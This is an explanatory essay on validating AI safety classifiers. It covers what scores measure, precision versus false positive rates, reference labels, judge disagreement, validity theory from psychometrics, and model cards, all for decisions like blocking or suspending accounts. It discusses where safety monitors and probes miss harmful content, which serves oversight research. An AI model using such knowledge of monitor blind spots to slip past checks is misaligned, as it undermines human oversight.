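# What a safety classifier must document before its scores are used in decisions

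## What a safety classifier's score is and what its declaration must cover

A safety classifier is a model that assigns text, images or whole conversations a score or label for harm, misuse or unsafe behaviour. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check what users send and what the chatbot returns. Online platforms run them on uploaded images, and researchers use them to count failures when they test a new model. Some classifiers are themselves large language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adapted copies of Claude, the company's chatbot model, each of which detects one type of harm. Several can run at once. Other classifiers are much smaller, such as probes, which are simple statistical models that take a language model's internal activity as input and can produce a score before the language model starts its reply.

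People and automated systems act on these scores, sometimes with serious consequences for whoever sent the message. A declaration is a document that states, for one version and one use of a classifier, what the score measures, how often the classifier is wrong, which people those error rates apply to, and which decisions the score should not be used for. Existing documents usually cover only some of this.

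### From message to decision

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the technology company Fujitsu, records a case that shows each step. The input is a user's request to Llama, an open language model, for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests reads the model's internal activity at the end of the request and returns a score of 0.998, on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier's output counts as a flag. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, this request produces a flag. The operator must still decide what to do with the flagged message, and could block it, log it and let it through, or send it to a person.

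Commercial services bundle the first few steps. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classifier that developers can build into their own products, uses a single frame from a war film as an example. The classifier returns thirteen scores, one for each category of harm. It flags the frame for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. The developer receives the scores and flags, but not the thresholds that connect them, and has to decide what to do next. OpenAI recommends using the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and warns against treating them as an automatic decision to block.

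How much harm a mistake does depends almost entirely on that last step. The harm is smallest when a flag only triggers a second check. For example, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computing time, but a miss is worse because the message never reaches the larger model.

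Blocking or altering a reply comes next. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. An innocent user loses one reply and can try rewording the question, but rewording doesn't help someone whose account has been closed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when someone tries to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through ChatGPT, OpenAI shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may bring longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A false accusation of this kind is serious even if the company later withdraws it, and a missed case may leave a child in danger.

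Human reviewers check the flag before many of these penalties are applied. A false flag takes up a reviewer's time and can expose them to more abusive material. Reviewers can't correct the classifier's misses, because harmful items scored below the threshold never enter the queue. Reports to the police do the most harm to a wrongly accused person, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* reserves them for conversations that indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

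Safety tests are different because no single wrong score hurts anyone. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's replies to difficult prompts, with human review as an additional check. If a grader tends to miss one kind of harmful reply, the measured failure rate is too low, and a developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The harm then falls on everyone who uses the model or suffers from its misuse.

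### The four outcomes and the rates

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 messages, of which 100 are truly harmful. Each message is either harmful or harmless and either flagged or not, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

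The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that are flagged, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The share of flags that are wrong uses the same 45 messages but divides them by all 125 flags, which gives 36%. A company that suspends accounts on a flag could therefore truthfully report a false positive rate of 5% while more than a third of its suspensions hit people who did nothing wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision is lower where harmful messages are rarer.

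Moving the threshold trades one error for another. Raising it removes some of the 45 false alarms but usually loses some of the 80 correct flags. A better classifier can improve one rate without worsening the other. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier for CSAM, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Recall would therefore stay about the same and precision would nearly double, because roughly the same number of correct flags would be divided by a total only 52% as large.

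fal, an early user of the classifier, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit, another early user, reported that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a measure of recall. Precision is much easier to measure in a live service, because reviewers only have to look at what the classifier flagged. To measure recall, they also have to find the harmful cases it missed.

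### Harmful request, harmful intent and unsafe reply

Calculating any of these rates requires messages that have been sorted into harmful and harmless. The sorting uses reference labels, which are judgements by people or another model that count as the right answers when someone measures errors. A reference label is separate from the construct, which is the property the designers want the score to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property.

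Llama answered the request about domestic violence with "I can't fulfill that request." Li and colleagues had trained a second probe, on the same internal activity, to predict whether the reply would be unsafe. Its score of 0.069 was right because the reply was a safe refusal. The first probe's score of 0.998 was also right because it measured whether the request was harmful, which it was. If a monitoring screen had shown only "unsafe: 0.998", a person counting the model's failures would have recorded a failure that hadn't occurred.

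Neither probe measured the user's intent, which is a third construct. The topic of a message is a poor guide to intent, since either a novelist or somebody who meant to frighten a partner could have sent that request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of test prompts, separates intent from topic by stating each task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, while keeping the area of harm, the type of task and the level of detail as constant as possible. If the versions came from unrelated prompts, the malicious ones might be more technical, and a model that responded to technical detail could appear to respond to intent.

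"Unsafe" can describe a request, a reply or the sender's intent, and different decisions depend on different ones. A filter on incoming messages can use a score for whether the request is harmful, but a test of a model's behaviour needs a score for whether the reply is unsafe. Suspending an account comes close to accusing the sender, so intent matters most.

Some existing classifiers already separate some of these judgments. *WildGuard* (2024) takes a request and a reply together and returns separate outputs for harm in the request, harm in the reply, and refusal. OpenAI has three categories for self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it, and content that encourages it or gives instructions. A single self-harm score would be a bad basis for deciding how to respond, because somebody who writes about wanting to hurt themselves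 needs help, while somebody who posts instructions may need to be stopped. The documentation also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, which is another reason that scores on replies can miscount unsafe behaviour.

Reference labels can also fail to measure the construct accurately. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from criminal justice. Developers want to predict which defendants will reoffend, but the records show only who was arrested again. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that different racial groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately but still be bad at predicting crime.

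The label on a chatbot reply depends on the instructions given to the annotator or judge model, which most readers of a safety score never see. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) had human annotators base the label only on what the response contained. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a judge model first checks whether the answer gives usable help towards the harmful goal. If it does, the answer counts as compliance, even when it also contains warnings or phrases of refusal. Answers that the judge marks as uncertain or as meaningless repetition stay in the total but count as neither compliance nor refusal. Dropping them from the total would have raised the rate of harmful compliance.

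Judges also disagree. Li and colleagues compared three judge models on conversations in which a user presses the model to agree with them. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two of the judges agreed with each other at 0.80, but the third, a dedicated safety classifier called Llama Guard, agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. The same classifier's error rate could therefore be quite different depending on which judge it is measured against.

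### The parts of a declaration

A full declaration has seven parts. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a short information sheet about the classifier that scored the war film, is a useful comparison because it covers some of them.

| Part | The question it answers | What OpenAI's sheet contains |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | What property should the score measure? | Definitions of thirteen categories |
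| Alternative explanations | What else could produce the same scores, and who has tested for it? | An account of how words for social groups can draw false predictions of hate, and of training data meant to reduce this |
| Applicable population | For which people, languages, content and period do the measured error rates hold? | The names of public test datasets and a mention of better accuracy in forty languages, without figures for each |
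| Error limits and confidence | How high could the error rates be, and how sure is that bound? | One summary figure per category, without a threshold, a false positive rate or a margin of error |
| Subgroup error rates | How often does the classifier err for each group of people or kind of content? | No figures by group |
| Context of use | For which decision, in what setting and with what human role, has someone validated the score? | A general purpose: helping developers protect users and applications |
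| Non-use boundary | For which decisions must nobody use the score? | No list |

The summary figure in the sheet is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, which shows that the classifier is much better at some categories than at others. But a developer could not use it to work out how many harmless messages a given threshold would flag.

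Alternative explanations for a score are perhaps the least familiar part of the declaration. In one set of tests by Li and colleagues, with prompts that changed the model's persona, a probe appeared to perform much better than its comparison method. But reply length alone separated the Llama cases almost perfectly, and the probe outperformed length on only one of the four model families. A high score might therefore reflect an answer's length as much as its danger.

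OpenAI describes each category score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. A score of 0.86 can be read as an 86% probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 86% of the cases it scores at 0.86 belong to the category. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns developers that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration, so a declaration must name the version it covers.

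### Three views of how much to require

The three main positions on using a classifier all require some evidence, but they differ on how much is enough.

The most demanding position is that every use of a score needs its own validity argument. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, bring this idea to AI from educational and psychological testing, where it dates back to the 1950s. They treat validity as dependent on the claim and the context, so evidence that supports blocking a message would not automatically support suspending its sender. A second position is that measured accuracy is enough. If a classifier agrees closely with good reference labels on new cases, its users can rely on it without settling exactly what it measures.

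The third position, open disclosure, is that developers should publish what they know about a classifier, including its weaknesses, and let others judge and improve it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) make this case for the new CSAM classifier in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They argue that the information in a model card, a public summary of a model's training, performance and limits, helps organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

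The three positions disagree on five questions. The first is whether good prediction makes alternative explanations irrelevant. The second is whether error rates hold for people and content outside the test, and how precisely they can be stated when harmful cases are rare. The third is whether error rates must be equal across groups or only reported. The fourth is whether written limits on use restrain what people do with a score. The fifth is whether a deployment gate, a rule that bars a use until stated requirements are met, should block the use if any one part of the declaration fails.

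## The view that every use of a score needs its own validity argument

Psychologists have long had to defend scores for properties that nobody can observe, such as anxiety or intelligence. Those who want a separate validity argument for every use accept that accuracy matters. They argue that an accuracy figure compares a score with one set of right answers, while decisions based on the score usually depend on more than its agreement with those answers.

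### Attributes with no agreed criterion

The simplest way to validate a test is against a criterion, an outcome that someone can record directly. For example, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks and later compares their scores with their job performance. If the scores predict performance, the employer doesn't need to know what attribute the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available outcome fully captures the attribute.

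Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation fully describes how well X predicts sweating. But if the developer claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The developer then has to find results that would differ depending on which interpretation is right. In the example, X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety fits this pattern much better than ambition does.

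Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the whole set of laws expected to connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The developer has to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one and not the other. Safety classifiers have the same problem with the terms "harassment" and "dangerous".

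The criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. A psychologist who checks a new test of rigidity against that rating has no reason to trust the rating more than the test. Reference labels for a safety classifier have the same weakness. When the classifier disagrees with an annotator, either could be wrong, but its measured error rate includes every disagreement.

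Sometimes a correlation can at least put bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower bound of 36% for creativity's share. Creativity then accounts for somewhere between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation, which is a wide range but more informative than saying the test "is valid".

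Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They put the burden of proof on the test and say that negative findings from a proper study should stop people from relying on it. Until there is evidence for the test, a practitioner may use its score only to suggest possibilities to confirm by other means, never as the basis for a final decision. By that rule, a poorly understood classifier's score could be used to send a conversation to a human reviewer but not to close an account.

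### One judgement and two threats

Cronbach and Meehl still treated construct validity as one of four types of validity. Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, merged the four. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as one overall judgement with six aspects. Evaluators ask whether the test covers the right content, whether people reach their answers by the process the theory assumes, and whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct. They also ask whether the results generalise, how the scores relate to other measures, and what happens when people use the scores. The judgement covers actions as well as interpretations, so anyone who wants to suspend an account because of a score has to justify the suspension as well as the interpretation of the score.

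Two kinds of failure threaten any such judgement. The first, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, occurs when a measure covers too little of the construct. An anxiety test that records only physical reactions, for example, leaves out worried thoughts. A harassment classifier trained only on insults and threats would have the same fault if it missed somebody who sent forty polite messages to a stranger's employer.

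A measure can also pick up something outside the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. A harassment classifier that reacts to a dialect partly measures who is speaking, just as a science test in difficult English partly measures English. Developers can test for such shortcuts, but an ordinary accuracy figure may not reveal either fault. If the test messages also consist of insults and threats, the classifier will show excellent recall even though it misses every harassment campaign conducted in polite language.

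### Four links from a conversation to a suspension

Messick's account is demanding but gives little guidance on where to begin. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, made it more practical in a chapter on validation in the 2006 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. His method is to write out the inferences that lead from a person's performance to a decision, then look for evidence for each. The four usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

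Suppose a chatbot company has a classifier that scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for whether the user is trying to get help hurting a particular person. The company wants to suspend any account with a conversation scoring above 0.9.

**Scoring** is the step from the conversation to the number. The company assumes that the classifier follows the score's written definition and applies it consistently. To support this, it needs the definition, the annotators' instructions, and a measure of how often trained annotators agree. A National Academies report on testing in the United States describes the same check for essays, where evaluators compare the marks different judges give under the same rules. If two trained annotators often disagree about whether a revenge fantasy counts, the classifier has no settled rule to follow. The company should also check that the classifier receives the whole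 conversation, since the last few messages alone could make a joke look like a plan.

**Generalisation** is the inference from this score to the score that equivalent conversations would receive. Similarly, a student who sits a different version of an exam on another day should get roughly the same mark. To check this, the company could reword the request, translate it, or move it to a different point in a long conversation, and run the classifier again. If a score of 0.93 falls to 0.60 when standard English replaces slang, the original score reflects the wording more than the request. Generalisation is harder for suspension because suspension applies to a person, and one conversation may be a poor sample of how that person uses the service.

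In **extrapolation**, the company infers from the text what the user wants to do. This is probably the weakest step, because intent isn't in the text. Test prompts that keep the topic fixed and vary the stated purpose are useful, but a person who means harm can leave the purpose out. Better evidence would come from investigators who judge a sample of accounts without seeing the scores, or from cases in which the user's later conduct became known. Both kinds of evidence are slow and expensive to collect, and the second will be available for few users.

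The last link, **decision**, runs from the user's intent to the suspension. Even a perfect measure of intent wouldn't show that suspension is the right response. The company assumes that suspending people prevents more harm than it causes. It therefore needs the precision of its flags on its own traffic, the success rate of appeals, and a comparison with milder responses such as a warning. It also needs some knowledge of what suspended users did next, because a user who moves to a chatbot with weaker safeguards may be no less dangerous.

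The claims that need evidence depend on how the score is used. If the company only sends high-scoring conversations to a reviewer, it has to show that these conversations are worth a reviewer's time and that the classifier doesn't miss too many others, but it no longer has to show that the score reveals intent. If it uses the scores to estimate how common such requests are each month, errors about individuals matter less, but a biased sample of conversations could make the estimate badly wrong. Kane asks for more evidence when the claim is more ambitious, so a separate argument for each use doesn't have to be long.

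### What the testing profession asks of developers

The testing profession has written much of this view into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The *Standards* are not law, but courts treat them as an authoritative source of expert opinion on testing. The 2014 edition rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" unless it comes with a stated interpretation and use.

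Several of its requirements would transfer easily to a safety classifier:

- The developer must state how users should interpret the scores, for which population, and what construct the test should measure. A rationale and a summary of the evidence must accompany each interpretation, and the summary must include findings that count against it.
- If nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation, or the evidence contradicts it, the developer must make that clear and strongly caution users. Where past experience suggests that people will misuse the test for certain decisions, the developer should warn against those decisions specifically.
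- A user who interprets the scores in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation and collect new evidence if necessary.
- When validation relies on human judges, the developer must describe their qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed.
- A developer who claims that using the test will produce a particular outcome must give the basis for expecting it.

OpenAI gives a caution of this kind when it warns against treating its moderation scores as an automatic decision to block. But its documentation does not mention specific decisions such as closing an account or contacting the police, which are foreseeable uses of a harm score.

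A new argument doesn't always require a new study. The *Standards* let developers use evidence from similar tests and settings, and warn that a small local study can be less informative than a large body of earlier results. They also base the amount of evidence needed on the stakes, and allow validation to stop, at least provisionally, once the case is well supported. This partly answers the objection that the view would create too much paperwork for developers. How much it helps depends on whether evidence from one chatbot service holds for another, and these services can differ greatly in their users and topics.

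In a National Academies volume, the chair of the committee that wrote the first version of the testing standards in 1954 recalls that the committee rejected a simpler arrangement, a seal of approval for good tests. It reasoned that any test has many possible uses, and that no official stamp could separate the sound ones from those that were unacceptable or that nobody had properly studied. The committee instead listed the questions that publishers should answer, so that a trained user could judge whether a test was adequate.

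The 2014 edition is still current, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents it, but a revision is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the group that would write it. The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revision for 10 April, and at a related session AERA and NCME invited reactions to major changes proposed for several chapters, including those on scoring and documentation. The new edition may cover automated systems more fully, since Zahner reports that NCME members who answered a survey about the revision wanted it to cover AI and machine learning.

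### How the idea entered machine learning

*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applied this way of thinking to debates about biased algorithms. Many systems rely on constructs such as socioeconomic status or risk of reoffending, and their designers have to choose an observable stand-in. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms to particular groups come from a mismatch between the construct and the stand-in. One example is a health-care algorithm that used past cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted cost well. Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a contested construct, so a measure of fairness needs its own validity argument.

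Coston and colleagues apply the idea to whether a predictive algorithm should be used for a decision at all. They ask that the algorithm be valid, align with the values of the people affected, and stay reliable as conditions change. Validity comes first because it is very hard to judge whether a system treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They also criticise release checklists, because a team that asks "have we performed all the steps?" already assumes that it will release the model, and may dismiss concerns so that it can.

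Their account of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child welfare, gives a good example of evidence for extrapolation. The tool estimates the risk that a child in a maltreatment report will later enter foster care. But the authorities decide on foster placement, so a high score might predict only what officials will do. The tool's evaluators found that children with high scores also had a greater risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. This supports reading the score as a measure of harm to children, because hospital records don't simply repeat the agency's own decisions. A chatbot company that tests its classifier only against its own moderators' past decisions has no comparable check.

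Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to decide how much evidence a claim needs. Suppose an AI system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One could claim that it will also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, or that it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics. The first claim concerns a criterion and goes only slightly beyond the evidence, whereas the second concerns a construct and goes much further. The result may therefore support the first claim even if it doesn't support the second.

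They also depart from Messick, who placed everything under construct validity. They separate five kinds of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) and let the claim determine which ones need evidence. "This classifier agrees with our trained reviewers on 90% of English messages" is fairly easy to support, but "This classifier detects people who intend harm" is much harder. A developer can always fall back on the first claim, but a company that suspends accounts for malicious intent still depends on the second, even if no one wrote it down.

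AI researchers often don't defend such claims. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks, or standard test sets, from papers at leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring method, and the paper's claims. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 27% used convenience sampling, which means choosing material because it is easy to obtain. Nearly half of the definitions that papers gave were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The review covers published benchmarks, not the classifiers that companies run on their services, so the percentages may not apply to those classifiers. But the findings do show that acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence that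 a test measures what its name suggests, and developers often use such tests to report how good a classifier is.

Official guidance has started to move in the same direction. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives rather than use the same test for everyone. The consequences of benchmark scores are also growing in Europe. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators used to decide which models pose systemic risk and therefore carry heavier obligations.

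### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

*The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, rejects the view that validity depends on use and offers a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid for measuring temperature whether a nurse or a cook uses it. In their view, Messick's definition mixes up whether a test measures something with how much evidence we have and whether we should act on the result.

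This objection is serious and seems partly right. If a classifier responds to the harmfulness of requests, it still does so when a company uses the score for suspensions. A developer should be able to establish this once for each version and population, without repeating the work for every customer. The definition is also usefully strict, because a classifier that tracks message length would fail the causal test even if it agreed well with the reference labels.

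But the decision to block a message depends on whether the request is harmful, while the decision to suspend its sender depends on the sender's intent. Evidence that harmfulness causes the scores does not show that intent does, so even under Borsboom's definition the company would need a new argument to use the scores for suspensions. The thermometer comparison works because the nurse and the cook both want to measure the same attribute, temperature.

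The causal definition is also hard to apply to categories that a company has created. "Content that violates our policy on threats" exists because someone wrote the policy, and it changes when someone edits it. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the features the policy describes are real enough to cause scores. That may work for explicit threats, but it is less clear what single attribute underlies a category that several departments negotiated. In practice, most of the disagreement is over which evidence a developer can reuse. Even if "validity" refers only to the link between attribute and score, the company still has to justify its threshold and the suspension, whatever that justification is called.

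### Whether consequences are part of validity

The other objection concerns the last part of Messick's judgement. James Popham, an American testing specialist, argued in 1997 that the consequences of testing matter but don't belong in the concept of validity. A mathematics score can accurately show what a pupil knows even if a school uses it cruelly. On this view, calling the cruelty a defect of validity confuses a factual question with an ethical one and makes both harder to answer.

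The 2014 *Standards* take a middle position that answers much of this. A bad consequence counts against validity only if its source is one of Messick's two threats. If an employment test leads to lower hiring rates for one group, the difference does not by itself make the interpretation invalid when it comes from a real difference in skills the job requires, but the interpretation is invalid when the cause is difficult vocabulary and the job needs only basic reading. A classifier that leads to more suspensions among speakers of one dialect calls for the same investigation, because the suspension figures alone don't show whether those users sent more threats or the classifier misread their dialect.

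Other harms do not come from measurement error. If people in distress learn that a chatbot company reports some conversations to the police, some of them may stop asking for help, even if every report is correct. The *Standards* would treat this as a reason to reconsider the use, not as evidence about what the score means, and Popham would agree. Under Kane's scheme, however, the harm bears directly on the decision link, because the company claimed that acting on the score would do more good than harm.

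Who has to produce the evidence matters more than the label. The *Standards* discuss a school district that uses a readiness test to decide which children may start kindergarten. The test may correctly predict who will struggle, but those children might gain the most from attending. The test's developer must show that the scores measure readiness, and the district must evaluate its policy of turning those children away. Similarly, a company that sells a safety classifier would have to show what its scores measure, and a platform that suspends people based on those scores would have to show that the suspensions do more good than harm.

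## The views that measured accuracy or open disclosure is enough

Writing a separate validity argument for every use is demanding for someone who only wants to keep threats out of a comment section. Two groups would require less. One treats a classifier as a filter and asks only for measured accuracy, with no further explanation. The other wants developers to publish what they know and let the people who run each service decide whether to use the scores.

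### Accuracy on new cases

People in the first group see a safety classifier as a tool for sorting messages, like a spam filter, rather than as a psychological test. They don't think it needs a theory of what it detects, just as a spam filter doesn't need a theory of spam. They want to know how often its results match good reference labels on new messages, and whether people are better off with it than without it.

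The alternatives to a classifier are often poor. With no filter, every threat reaches its target. A keyword list that blocks "kill" also blocks a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process. Human reviewers understand context better, but in *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and whose mental health suffers from what they read. They also cite evidence of bias in human moderation. A classifier that measures malice badly could still do better than all of these.

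OpenAI's work on its early moderation model provides some evidence for this. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0.09% of messages in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic counted as self-harm content. When a classifier helped choose which messages to label, 1.85% did, so the same amount of reading turned up about twenty times as many. The team was collecting training examples, but a review queue could benefit in the same way, without anyone having to settle exactly what the score measures.

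The view that measured accuracy is enough is much older than machine learning. In the 1910s, psychologists checked tests for salespeople and streetcar drivers against measures of how well those people did their jobs. By the 1940s, many testers defined validity as the correlation between a test and a criterion, such as job performance. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". A test could therefore have many validities, one for each outcome it predicted.

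This approach works well when people agree on the criterion. Research on American college admissions, for example, needed no theory of intelligence to find that test scores and school grades predicted later results fairly well, while a wide range of personality measures added little. But someone still had to decide that college grades were the right thing to predict. For a safety classifier, the equivalent decision is in the policy that annotators follow.

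Machine learning came to a similar position because of a funding problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how AI researchers in the 1960s promised quick solutions to problems such as translation and object recognition. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of disappointment, the US defence research agency DARPA needed a way to tell whether its funding was producing progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors worked on the same narrow problem with the same public training data, and DARPA judged their results on data they hadn't seen.

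Modern benchmarks also have a public leaderboard, and beating the best earlier score has become the main way to justify a new method. Some researchers call this the "iron rule" of the field. Its great advantage is that a funder or customer can compare two systems without trusting anyone's explanation of how they work.

### From a benchmark score to a decision rule

An evaluator computes a benchmark score by comparing the classifier's output with the reference label for each test message, recording the size of the mistake, and averaging over all the messages. This average error is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where n is the number of messages, f(xᵢ) is the output for message i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the rule for scoring a mistake.

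That average describes the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Michael Kane's method from educational testing to set out what else has to be true before anyone can conclude more. Four of their inferences apply to a filter that blocks messages:

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The filter errs about as often on new messages from the same source | The test messages are independent of the classifier, form a random sample from that source, and are numerous enough |
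| Extrapolation | It errs about as often on other relevant test sets | Performance holds up across related problems and kinds of data, and the score is informative about other error measures |
| Conceptualisation | It errs about as often at the task itself, such as detecting threats | The labels describe that task, the messages cover its varieties, and the error measure reflects success at it |
| Decision | The operator should block messages above the threshold | The rule reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no bad wider effects |

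The accuracy view has a strong case for the first row. If its three conditions hold, ordinary statistics links the test result to new messages, and no theory of the construct is needed. Benchmarks are also good for ranking systems. When researchers rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the old models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. That is reassuring for a company choosing between two classifiers, but one deciding whether to block messages needs the error rates themselves, which did change.

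The last row needs a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, which no test set can supply. In the random sample described by Markov and colleagues, 0.55% of messages counted as harassment. Suppose a service with the same share receives 100,000 messages, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter stops 440 of the 550 harassing messages but also blocks about 4,970 harmless ones. It is better than no filter only if letting one harassing message through does at least eleven times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true on a forum for abuse survivors, but it is less obvious on a site where people discuss the news.

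People who hold the accuracy view can accept this judgement, because they already ask whether outcomes improve. But they then also need evidence about outcomes, and a benchmark measures only how well the classifier agrees with labels.

### Publishing what the developer knows

A service's operators are usually best placed to weigh the harm of missing a threat against the harm of blocking a joke. Supporters of open disclosure conclude that a developer should describe the classifier as honestly as it can and leave the decision to the operators.

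Their standard format is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record to accompany a released model. It covers the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended-use section should also list out-of-scope uses, an idea borrowed partly from warning labels on food and toys. Developers should report and justify the thresholds they used, ideally with a slider that lets readers see the errors at other thresholds. Results should include confidence intervals and separate figures for different groups of people, including combinations such as older women.

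"Model Cards for Model Reporting" has two sample cards. One describes a text classifier from Perspective API, a Google-owned service that scores comments for toxicity. The card includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation" and rules out judgements about specific individuals. It compares two versions of the classifier. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and the later one performed more evenly across such words. The card measures this with a statistic that doesn't depend on a threshold, so a website owner couldn't use it to work out how many harmless comments a particular threshold would remove. The other sample card, for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, does report error rates at a stated threshold, with 95% confidence intervals.

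Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to follow a careful review that had found the model's foreseeable benefits greater than its foreseeable risks, not to replace the decision about whether to release it. They admit that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits. Hartmann and colleagues carried out such an audit, sending more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. They found systematic errors without access to the models' inner workings, but they still ask the providers to be more open about limitations and to give better guidance on setting thresholds.

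Child-safety researchers took up the idea because their field had almost no documentation. In November 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published a survey of nearly 1,300 teenagers who had suffered sexual victimisation online. Many of the cases took place on large platforms that promise to detect abuse, and 39% of the teenagers named Snapchat. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) used the survey to argue that nobody outside the companies could tell how well their detection tools worked.

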